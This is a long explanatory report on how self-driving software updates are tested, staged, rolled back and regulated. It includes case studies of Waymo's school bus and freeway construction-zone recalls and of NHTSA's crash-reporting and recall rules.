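More training does not always help. *MindDrive* (2025) describes a driving model that practised in a simulator and did best after two rounds. With further rounds, its success rate fell from 55.09 to 45.12 per cent, which the researchers attribute to forgetting. Retraining can also make a car drive too cautiously. In the tests in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), retraining a whole planner by trial and error gave it a near-perfect collision score of 0.99, but it made little progress. A more targeted method matched that score and forgot 41 per cent fewer cases.

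In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an update beats the software already in service, a question companies face before each release. They fine-tuned two research planners on recordings of real driving, one group of situations after another. They did this 24 times, using four training methods and different orders of the groups, and had each final version drive 56 scenes of 20 seconds in a simulator. None was measurably better than the planner it started from.

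The weaker planner had plenty of room to improve, since it passed only 32 of the 56 scenes at the start. Over its 12 series of updates, 146 passes (38 per cent) became failures and 56 failures (19 per cent) became passes.

For the stronger planner, most of the damage came from fine-tuning on one group of situations. With one training method, this moved the planned paths in the other six groups an average of about 8 metres further from the paths that human drivers had taken. Mixing in 512 stored examples from each earlier group prevented nearly all of this, except when the damaging group came first and there were no stored examples to use. A company that keeps its original training data can avoid this problem. Training on all the groups at once also recovered much of the loss, but the resulting planners did not outscore the originals.

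The 56-scene test could reliably detect only large changes, so Li and colleagues also tested eight of the final versions on 630 scenes, and all eight scored below the original planners. The planners were small research models with 2 million and 6 million parameters, and the training data did not target their known failures, so a robotaxi company may well do better. But it cannot assume that new data will improve a planner, and an average score can hide scenes that the planner no longer passes.

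### Checking that nothing else has broken

Regression testing checks changed software by rerunning the tests that earlier versions passed. In ordinary programs, engineers can often rerun only the tests for code near the change. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that this doesn't work for autonomous systems, because a change in one part affects other parts. If new perception software places a cyclist 20 centimetres further left, for example, the predicted path changes, and the car may brake where it used to overtake.

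The planner test that needs the fewest resources is an open-loop test, which compares the planned path with what a human driver did in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated car, so each decision affects what happens next. Li and colleagues found that 6 of the 12 updates to the weaker planner passed on an open-loop measure, although all 6 drove worse than the original in closed loop. The average distance from the human's path is the same whether the planned path is a metre off towards an empty verge or a metre off towards oncoming traffic. Li and colleagues recommend using closed-loop results to decide on a release and open-loop results to detect a complete breakdown.

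Closed-loop tests can mislead as well. *LaWanle* (2026) describes attempts to repair driving models that failed at simple turns. Two retrained versions improved by 0.082 and 0.094 in one simulator but did not improve in two others. The researchers then trained a comparison model for the same number of extra steps without the new data, and most of the improvement appeared there too. Without that comparison, they would have credited the new data. Success in one simulator is weak evidence that a repair will work on the road if the repair does not carry over to other simulators. Companies therefore also need track tests and supervised driving before release.

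In *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026) built 224 simulated tests for two driver-assistance functions in seven kinds of car. The full set took 59 hours to run. To choose a smaller set to rerun after an update, they recorded how close each test had come to failing before it. If the car must stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead, a test in which it came within 21 metres is a better candidate for rerunning than one in which it stayed 60 metres back.

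Across five updates, this saved about 3.3 hours on average and found 78.8 per cent of the tests that would have failed. Saving three hours hardly justifies missing one failing test in five, and a company can save more time by running simulations on many computers at once. The ranking is more useful for deciding which tests to run first, since an early failure lets engineers stop and correct the change.

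### Releasing in stages

Software companies often release a change to a series of growing groups, which Microsoft calls deployment rings. The first ring is just large enough to run the standard tests and catches mistakes such as wrong settings before any customer gets the change. The next ring adds some real users. A robotaxi company could start with cars that have safety drivers, then update a few driverless cars in one city, and then the rest.

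A small stage catches common faults but misses rare ones. The sequential test described earlier needed an average of about 11,000 relevant encounters to detect a raised fault rate, which took 11 days in a fleet with 1,000 such encounters a day. One per cent of that fleet has only 10 a day, so the same test would take about 1,100 days, or three years, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

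Engineers may not need the full test if one event is enough to prove a fault. The table gives the chance that the same fleet has at least one failure in a week.

| How often the new software fails | 1% of the fleet | 10% of the fleet | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 encounters | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 200 encounters | 30% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 2,000 encounters | 3% | 30% | 97% |

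A clean week on 1 per cent of the fleet therefore rules out only very common faults. Engineers can learn more from a small stage by sending its cars where the situation is common. If those cars meet ten times as many school buses as usual, the time needed falls from 1,100 days to 110. Engineers can also run the new software in shadow mode on the whole fleet, which provides far more encounters but doesn't show how other drivers would react to it.

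The sequential test needs an average of between five and six failures, even in a smaller stage. Failures happen less often in a smaller stage, so the test takes longer, but fewer further failures happen while engineers investigate. If they take ten days to respond to an alarm, the whole fleet would have about five more failures in that time, and 1 per cent of the fleet would probably have none.

Releasing an urgent repair slowly is also risky, because the other cars still have the old fault. If that fault causes one violation every two days across the fleet, holding the repair at 1 per cent of the cars for a month allows about 15 more violations. A company can avoid choosing between a fast release and a slow one by restricting the unrepaired cars, but this reduces service.

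### Going back to the old version

If a release causes trouble, the company can roll it back to the previous version. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that Tesla did this in October 2021, less than a day after a release that caused false braking. Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On others it restored earlier software, switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, or did both. It tested a corrected version overnight and released it the following morning. By 12 November, every car had that version or a later one.

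Tesla received 39 customer reports, about one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the public trial by saying it was "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions" inside the company. But an ordinary change of power mode caused the fault, which Tesla's engineers reproduced within a day once they were looking for it.

Rollback works best when the release added a new feature. If the release was a repair, going back to the old version brings back the old fault, so the company has to choose the less dangerous version or restrict how the cars operate. The old version must also still work with the current maps and servers. Switching off one function can be safer than restoring the whole old version, if engineers have already built in the switch and the car can drive safely without that function.

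### Whether miles on earlier software count

After an update, a company has few miles on the new version and perhaps hundreds of millions on older ones. Researchers disagree about whether the old miles are evidence that the new version is safe.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that tests support a reliability claim only for the version that was tested. It says that carrying evidence over to a new version is probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain exactly how the new model differs from the old one. Waymo's school bus fault supports this view, since any record the cars had with school buses before the August 2025 release could not show how they would behave after it.

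The strict position makes some claims impossible to prove. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than 16 months on a single version to reach the 275 million miles without a death in RAND's calculation. Freezing the software for that long would also leave known faults uncorrected.

Supporters of counting old miles point out that an update leaves much of the system unchanged, and that engineers have reasons to expect the new version to be at least as safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises methods that use this expectation. For example, if engineers are 95 per cent sure that the old version met a safety limit and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse, the chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5 + 10 = 15 per cent. So even before the new version has driven a mile,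 they can be at least 85 per cent sure that it meets the limit.

The 90 per cent figure needs its own evidence, which could come from checking how many of a company's past updates later proved worse than the versions they replaced. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the reliability growth models described earlier to 51 months of Waymo's test driving, during which the company kept updating its software. It checked how accurately each model had forecast disengagements rather than trusting any one of them. Even an accurate trend only describes typical updates, so the next one may be an exception.

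A compromise is to count old miles at a discount. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes this for cars that move to a new area, where companies tend to count either all the earlier evidence or none of it. The same reasoning could apply to new software. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles on old versions and 5 million on the new one without a certain kind of crash. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the crash rate is:

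- 1 per 1.7 million miles if only the new miles count
- 1 per 5 million miles if each old mile counts as a tenth of a mile
- 1 per 35 million miles if all the miles count fully

The result depends mostly on the discount, and there is no formula for choosing it. A high weight is easier to defend for crashes that involve unchanged parts, such as the brakes, than for decisions by a retrained planner.

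Releasing new software in stages lets a company collect evidence while limiting the risk. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* also describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company lets the new version drive only as far as the evidence so far supports, then uses those miles to justify the next stage. If engineers have no earlier evidence and start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, n miles without a failure give a probability of n/(n + m) that the next m miles will also be free of failures. To be 95 per cent sure of a failure-free stage, they could add only about 5 per cent to the total mileage each time, so a tenfold increase would take 45 stages. Sound evidence from tests and earlier versions lets them take larger steps.

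### Delivering the update safely

Most companies now send updates over the air, through a mobile or Wi-Fi connection. Clougher (2026), in *The Upsides And Downsides Of Over-The-Air Software Updates For Modern Cars*, lists flawed downloads and cybersecurity problems among the drawbacks. An attacker who could send software to every car could take over the fleet, so companies sign their updates. The company uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the file, and the car checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has altered the file, the check fails and the car rejects the file. A valid signature proves where the software came from, but the software can still be dangerous.

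An attacker might also send an old version that has a valid signature and a known weakness. Cars can guard against this by refusing any version older than the one they have, but that also blocks rollbacks. To roll back, the company then has to reissue the old software under a new version number.

An update may stop halfway if the car loses power or its connection. Many systems therefore have two storage areas and write the new software to the one not in use. The car switches to the new software only after checking the complete file, and switches back if it fails to start. Bombarda and colleagues give 70 to 150 control computers as typical of modern vehicles and industrial systems. Updating several of them safely is harder, because if only some change, a new program may send data that an old one misreads.

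When owners can decline updates, their cars end up running many different combinations of software. Ten optional updates that can be installed in any combination allow 2^10, or 1,024, software configurations for the same car, and no manufacturer will test them all. A robotaxi company can avoid most of these combinations because it decides what each car runs, though it still has two versions on the road during every staged release.

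Owners also delay urgent repairs. In May 2024, Ford began notifying owners of a software error that could cut drive power in 9,312 vehicles. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V330* (2026) lists 8,446 vehicles as repaired by the end of 2025, so 9 per cent were still unrepaired after a year and a half. The number repaired reached 9,195 in the next quarter.

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, sets rules for software updates in countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing updates. The manufacturer must protect updates from tampering, record which software each type of vehicle has, and check whether a change affects anything that regulators approved. After a failed or interrupted update, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must also tell the user what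 an update changes and prevent driving during installation if that would be unsafe.

ISO 24089, a voluntary international standard from 2023, describes the engineering work in more detail, from preparing an update package to managing its release across a fleet. Both documents mainly govern the process, so a company can follow every step and still release a harmful change if its tests did not include the situation where the harm occurs.

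### Harmful updates at Volvo and Jeep

Volvo released its faulty brake software on 25 April 2025. The fault appeared only if a driver selected a mode that uses the electric motor to slow the car and coasted downhill for more than a minute and a half without touching the pedals. Pressing the brake pedal might then have no effect. Few test drives include such a long descent without braking, and a test of the rear-view camera would not include one.

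Volvo received the first report of the fault on 13 May, reproduced it on 11 June and warned owners the next day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025). Volvo knew of three accidents, with no injuries. The version of the recall report that NHTSA received on 12 June listed 14,014 affected cars. Twelve days later Volvo reduced the number to 11,469 by counting only cars that had downloaded the faulty software. About 1,000 of them still lacked the correction on 15 July, although Volvo had told owners not to drive until they had installed it.

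A Jeep update caused trouble much faster. WardsAuto reported that some Wrangler 4xe hybrids lost power after their owners installed new infotainment software on 10 October 2025, and some owners were stranded. The update could disrupt communication between the car's wireless unit and the computer that controls its hybrid drive, and that computer could then restart while the car was moving. On 14 October, NHTSA called the manufacturer, FCA US, about more than 200 complaints, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). FCA US opened its investigation that day, although customers had been reporting problems to it since 10 October. It stopped the power losses by changing its "backend policy", while a final remedy for the 24,238 recalled vehicles was still being developed.

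A first stage of 1 per cent would probably have exposed the Jeep fault. At the same complaint rate, its roughly 242 vehicles would be expected to produce two complaints to NHTSA in four days, with an 86 per cent chance of at least one. For Volvo, 1 per cent of the affected cars would have been about 115. The whole group had three accidents in two months, so the chance of at least one among those 115 cars in that time was about 3 per cent.

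## Two robotaxi faults followed from first event to recall

Public filings document two faults in Waymo's robotaxis through almost the whole loop. In one, cars drove past stopped school buses, and in the other, they drove into closed freeway lanes. For each fault, Waymo installed a repair in every car within 80 days of the first event it reported, far sooner than Ford or Tesla could reach all the owners in their recalls. Similar incidents still occurred after both repairs.

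### Why cars drove past stopped school buses

Drivers who stop for a school bus must stay there until the bus switches off its red lights and folds in its stop arm. After the release of 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's software predicts other road users' intentions, this duty came into conflict with the feature that keeps the cars out of the way of priority vehicles. Waymo explained the failure in its recall report to NHTSA:

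1. The car slowed or stopped for the school bus.
2. The software calculated that the car might be holding up the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The software gave clearing the way a higher priority than waiting, and the car drove on.

For example, if the software predicts that a bus is about to pull out, a car waiting in front of it looks like an obstacle.

Waymo pointed out that the sensors kept working as the cars drove past, so the software could still brake for a child in view. But children often cross in front of the bus, where a passing driver cannot see them until they step out, and at 20 mph a car covers nearly 9 metres every second.

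After the hotfix, a car stays where it is for flashing lights or an extended stop arm, even if the software calculates that it is in the way. Waymo does not mention any change to the prediction method. The hotfix therefore removed one reason for driving on but left others, such as failing to notice the stop arm. Waymo included other school bus improvements in the same release, so a later fall in violations would not show which change had caused it.

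### From the first event to the recall report

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days since the first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | A car drives on before a bus retracts its stop arm | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a hotfix | 38 |
| 5 November | The first cars receive it | 44 |
| 17 November | The last cars receive it | 56 |
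| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report for 3,067 vehicles | 79 |

In the 22 September event, the car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on. Waymo found the event through its own field monitoring and only later identified it as the first caused by this fault. CBT News reports that a Waymo car passed a bus unloading children in Atlanta on the same date. This may be the same event, but Waymo's report does not name a city.

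A media report about the Atlanta event led NHTSA to open its investigation. NHTSA concluded that there had probably been similar incidents before, based on its contact with Waymo and the about two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving. Waymo later listed 12 citations that it linked to the fault, the earliest from 25 September.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing an increase in how often its cars passed stopped buses. Waymo gives only the month, so outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers or NHTSA acted first. The word "increased" in Waymo's account suggests that its cars had sometimes passed stopped buses before the August release. If so, some violations had other causes, and fixing the new fault would not have prevented them.

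Waymo tested the hotfix and then released it in stages over 12 days. The last of the 12 citations dates from 14 November, when some cars had not yet received the update.

The recall report came 23 days after the last car had received the repair. Before then, Topka, of NHTSA, had emailed Waymo on 24 November about the Austin school district's complaint, and the agency had sent a formal letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), on 3 December. Waymo had decided on the recall the day before that letter. Waymo mentions neither the email nor the investigation in its chronology, so it is unclear how much they influenced the decision.

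### School bus violations after the repair

The citations alone are limited evidence that the repair worked. All 12 date from before 17 November. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of no citations in the next 23 days would be only about 1.6 per cent, by the before-and-after test described earlier. But Waymo counted only the citations that it attributed to this fault, and a citation can take weeks to arrive. The Thanksgiving holiday also reduced the number of school buses on the road.

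The school districts recorded violations regardless of cause. In one of Austin's 19 violations, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Claims Journal reports six violations in Atlanta, whereas Education Week had reported nine. Even using the lower figure, the two districts recorded 25 violations, about twice the number of citations that Waymo linked to the fault. The others may not have led to citations, or Waymo may have attributed them to something else.

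The five Austin violations that followed Waymo's assurance about software updates are only weak evidence that the hotfix didn't work. The rollout lasted until 17 November, so the cars involved may not have received it yet. By early January the district knew of 20 incidents, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

Two more incidents, on 12 and 14 January 2026, clearly came after the repair. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, described the first in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

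At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The car stopped, and several human drivers then went past the bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

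This failure differed from the one in the recall. The car stopped correctly and requested remote assistance, but a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. Changing the software's priorities could not have prevented this unless the change also stopped the car from acting on such an answer. Possible fixes include better camera views and training for remote staff, or requiring two people to agree before a car passes a bus.

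Even a small error rate among remote staff can matter. Suppose cars ask for help in 1 of every 100 encounters with a stopped bus, and staff wrongly clear them to go in 1 of every 50 answers. The fleet would then average one violation per 5,000 encounters, even if the software never made a mistake.

The NTSB's account, released in March 2026, is preliminary. The board was still determining the probable cause of this and the other Austin incidents and intended to issue safety recommendations.

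### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced the earlier investigation with recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The total number of incidents is not public, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as identifying "a large number of reported incidents", of which "a majority" happened after 17 November 2025.

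That majority shows that the repair did not end the violations, but the repair may still have had an effect. It was completed 56 days after the first known event and 354 days before the query. If NHTSA counted incidents over all 410 days, a constant daily rate would have put 86 per cent of them after the repair.

Suppose NHTSA found 20 incidents before the repair was complete and 30 afterwards. The daily rate fell by 76 per cent if the 30 were spread over the full 354 days, but by only 37 per cent if they all happened by the end of March 2026 and the count ended then. Neither figure is adjusted for school holidays or for the growth of the fleet, which was driving almost twice as many miles a week by mid-2026 as in October 2025.

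Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This fits NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. In that case, a further change in the spring, perhaps a new software release or new instructions for remote staff, may have solved the problem.

Violations may also have continued without citations, since the event of 22 September 2025 did not lead to one. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Waymo could strengthen its case by publishing how often its cars met stopped school buses in those months and how often they failed to wait.

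### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Five more cars made the same kind of mistake on 19 April. The next day Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the events, and it restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them.

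Those measures did not prevent the next group of events. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Wilkins describes a couple whose Waymo sped through a freeway construction zone that month while police chased it.

Information about planned closures can keep a car out of a construction zone only if it is correct and reaches the car in time. Otherwise the car has to recognise the zone from its cones and signs. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo said that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second explanation resembles the school bus fault, in which the software also did something reasonable at the wrong moment. Moving into an empty lane to avoid a hazard may be safer, but not when the lane is closed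 for people working there.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, one day after the seven events, and decided on 8 June to conduct a recall. NHTSA dates Waymo's first report of recall 26E035 to 12 June. NHTSA also published a version from 17 June, in which Waymo described the planned repair only in general terms and said it would update the report once the repair was in place. In the next version, on 2 July, Waymo stated that it had begun updating cars on 16 June.

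The update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones more reliably and prioritise them over other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, which reduces the danger if the car has already entered. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June, after a 37-day break, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. It presumably used only updated cars for these trips until then, although it does not say so.

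This repair took 79 days from the first event in Phoenix, compared with 56 for the school bus fault. But Waymo kept its cars off freeways for the last part of that time, so fewer people were at risk while engineers worked. Its school bus report mentions no similar restriction.

TNW argued that the service had not been ready for freeways, because construction zones are common there. The same criticism would be weaker for the towed pickup in Phoenix, which was a very unusual sight, whereas testers can plan for cones, closure signs and workers. The cars may still have handled nearly all construction zones correctly and failed only at a few unusual layouts, but Waymo has not published how many zones they drove through.

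### New incursions and California's restriction

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November 2026, according to the recall documents that Rivers describes. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three cars entered another construction closure. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* places that closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

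The events of 9 November show that the cars could still enter closed lanes, but they are little evidence of how much the update had helped, because three days is a very short test. Eight events in 37 days is about one every four or five days. If they occurred independently, the chance of at least one in the next three days would have been 48 per cent without any improvement, and 28 per cent if the update had halved the rate.

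Rivers reports another incident on 10 November. Highway patrol officers were holding a traffic break, in which a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to slow the vehicles behind it. Police use traffic breaks to clear debris or deal with an accident further ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*). A Waymo car tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

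On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones was "an imminent hazard to public safety". He added that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the events of 18 May. The restriction will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

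Waymo stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country on 18 November, a week after the state acted. In May, by contrast, the company had imposed its own restriction within a day. The facts in November were arguably more worrying, because Waymo had already tried to repair the fault.

Waymo filed recall 26E086, for closed freeway lanes, on 19 November and announced it the next day, so some news reports give the later date. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles running the fifth or sixth generation of its driving system. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all running the fifth. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It was still working on a final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

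### The recall over manual traffic control

On the same day, Waymo filed a second recall, over intersections where police officers or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had been obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

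A human driver who briefly loses sight of an officer usually remembers the last signal, but software needs a rule for how long a signal remains valid. If the signal expires too soon, the car may move into cross traffic when a truck passes in front of the officer. If it expires too late, the car may stay at the intersection after the officer has left. Engineers can test both cases in simulation by hiding the officer for different lengths of time.

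The traffic break happened four days after Waymo completed this update. Like the earlier case, it required the car to follow police instructions that overrode the normal rules, but a weaving patrol car looks nothing like an officer's hand signal, so an update for intersections would probably not have helped. Hogan expects many more such situations to appear one at a time. A company can reduce their number by searching its recordings for every way police direct traffic, instead of fixing only the one that led to a crash.

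### Evidence that the repairs worked

Waymo made the repairs within weeks, but whether they worked remained uncertain for much longer. NHTSA opened its recall query almost a year after the last car had received the school bus hotfix. In the freeway case, the first of the new events in the November recall came more than three months after the rollout ended.

If there were no closed-lane events between 25 June and 1 October, that was only weak evidence that the freeway repair had worked, although Waymo could reasonably have thought it had. The earlier events had come in only three groups, on 11 April, 19 April and 18 May, during roughly 190 days of public freeway service. With each group counted as one event, the chance of 98 days without another would have been about 29 per cent even if the repair had done nothing.

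The raw counts do not show a clear improvement either. Waymo reported 13 entries into construction zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 entries into closed lanes in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The daily rate was about 20 per cent lower in the autumn, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But if Waymo's freeway driving had tripled between the two periods, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 73 per cent. Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it does not provide the mileage needed to calculate that rate.

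The number of encounters matters just as much for school buses. Waymo's 12 citations came from about 40 school days. That would be one citation per 3,300 encounters if its cars met 1,000 stopped buses a day, or one per 330 if they met 100. Outsiders would need the actual number of encounters to compare the cars with human drivers, and separate counts for the months before and after the repair to judge its effect.

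Even a well-measured rate would not explain why incidents continued. The repair may have missed some situations, a later release may have brought the fault back, or a different fault may have produced the same result, as when the remote assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer. The first two possibilities call for better software tests, whereas an error by remote staff may require changes to training or procedures. The public record gives a cause for only one of the school bus incidents after the repair, and it does not show whether the autumn freeway events shared a cause with those in May.

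Waymo cannot use driving on California's freeways to meet the state's condition for lifting its restriction, because KQED reports that the order covers testing as well as normal operation. After eight events in 37 days, Waymo would need about 17 days of ordinary freeway driving without another event to reach the 5 per cent level in the before-and-after test, or about 41 days if the eight events were really four groups of two. It will have to rely on simulation, closed tracks and driving in other states, where the closures may look different from the one at Burlingame.

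## Reporting duties, recalls and the power to stop a fleet

Before restricting a fleet, a regulator has to find out what the cars are doing. The company holds most of the evidence, including recordings, mileage and records of which software each car ran. US law requires companies to disclose some of this in crash reports and recall notices. But many faults do not cause a crash, so regulators also rely on complaints, news reports and their own investigations.

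### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA has required reports of certain crashes since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to companies that NHTSA names, which numbered 106 in May 2026, and covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises.

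A crash on a public road counts as reportable if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the software handed control to the driver just before the impact.

| Deadline | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, except tow-aways |
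| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of expected damage, and cheaper ones in which the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

A robotaxi company may have to report a crash even if its car touched nothing, for example when the robotaxi brakes sharply and the driver behind swerves into a wall. The deadline runs from the first allegation, which could be a customer's complaint or a newspaper article, so the company can't wait until it has checked the facts. A late or incomplete report can cost up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

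Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report serious crashes within one day and update the report after ten days, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). They now have to update a report only if they learn something materially new. The amendment also removed the requirement to report tow-away crashes involving Level 2 systems and some minor robotaxi crashes, and it ended most duplicate reports. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319.

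Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, was glad that NHTSA had kept the programme but objected to the dropped reports. It also said in *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the amendment did little about crashes that companies fail to report. This is a bigger problem for privately owned cars than for robotaxis, because a robotaxi operator will nearly always notice a crash, while a carmaker may never hear about one if the car sends no data and the owner doesn't complain.

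### What the crash reports leave out

None of the known school bus violations involved a collision, so the order did not require Waymo to report them. It also does not require a report when a car enters a closed freeway lane without hitting anything, or when a hundred cars stop in traffic at once. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). This interference may not result in a crash report either.

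NHTSA asked for comments on the order in 2026 and kept it unchanged. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to require mileage, because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. NHTSA can request mileage and other details once it opens an investigation. It rejected independent verification because that would delay the first reports.

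The argument about speed is good because a rough report after five days is more useful for finding a defect than a verified one after two months. The argument about mileage is weaker. NHTSA expects 67 companies with automated driving systems to file reports and allows two hours for each report. If each monthly mileage figure also took two hours, the 67 companies together would need 1,608 hours a year, adding about 8 per cent to the total.

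The published counts are easy to misread without mileage figures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 537 relevant incidents involving automated driving systems in NHTSA's data for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, a rise of 90 per cent. But Waymo's total driverless mileage grew from about 50 million miles at the end of 2024 to 220.6 million by March 2026, so more driving could explain the whole rise. The reporting rules also changed halfway through 2025. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) concludes that such counts are useful for spotting incidents but cannot by themselves show which system is safer.

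NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without personal details. Companies may also ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and parts of the written crash description. Outsiders need these details to connect a crash with a particular release or to judge whether a restriction was working. NHTSA sees the full report, but it says federal law prevents it from passing the confidential parts even to state governments.

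*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports on filings that list one of Tesla's driving systems as engaged. The filings were redacted, so it was unclear how much the public could learn from them. Such a filing shows that the system was on during the 30 seconds before the crash, but not that it caused the crash.

The current order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation. It also plans a rule on testing automated driving systems that would identify measures for tracking safety, according to an entry published by the Office of Management and Budget. But the agency has withdrawn a proposed voluntary programme for safety and transparency, the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *NHTSA proposes updates to federal brake standards for autonomous vehicles* (2026). New federal guidance on topics such as safety cases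 and work zones is still at the comment stage and will be voluntary.

### When a software fault becomes a recall

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA does not approve a car or its software before sale. Its main power comes afterwards, through recalls. Federal law treats an automated driving system as motor vehicle equipment, so a fault in its software can be a safety defect, just as a cracked brake hose can.

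A manufacturer has to notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a defect affects safety, but the repair can come later. A defect affects safety if it creates an unreasonable risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Waymo reported its June 2026 freeway recall four days after deciding on it, while the remedy was still under development (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

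A company can also finish the repair before filing a recall, as Waymo did with the school bus fault, but it still has to file because the defect was in cars on public roads. In October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla why it had sent out an update to help Autopilot detect emergency vehicles without filing a recall. If carmakers could fix defects silently, the regulator would have no list of affected vehicles and no reason to check the repair. A recall also brings years of follow-up, and in its letter to Waymo, NHTSA reminded the company to file eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones.

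The deadline has a weakness because the company largely controls when the five days begin. In the school bus case, Waymo's board decided on a recall 33 days after its safety committee ordered the hotfix. A company may need time to work out how dangerous a fault is, and urgent repairs should not have to wait for legal review. The law limits the delay by also considering what a company should have known. In November 2024 Ford agreed to a penalty of up to $165 million, partly for recalling faulty rear-view cameras too late. It had to spend $45 million of that on improving its testing and analysis of safety data.

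In a recall query, such as the one into Waymo's school bus repair, NHTSA can demand documents and data. Companies that give false or incomplete answers risk penalties. The agency may close the query if it finds the repair adequate. Otherwise, the company may agree to a wider recall or a better remedy. If it refuses, NHTSA can hold a hearing and order specific action.

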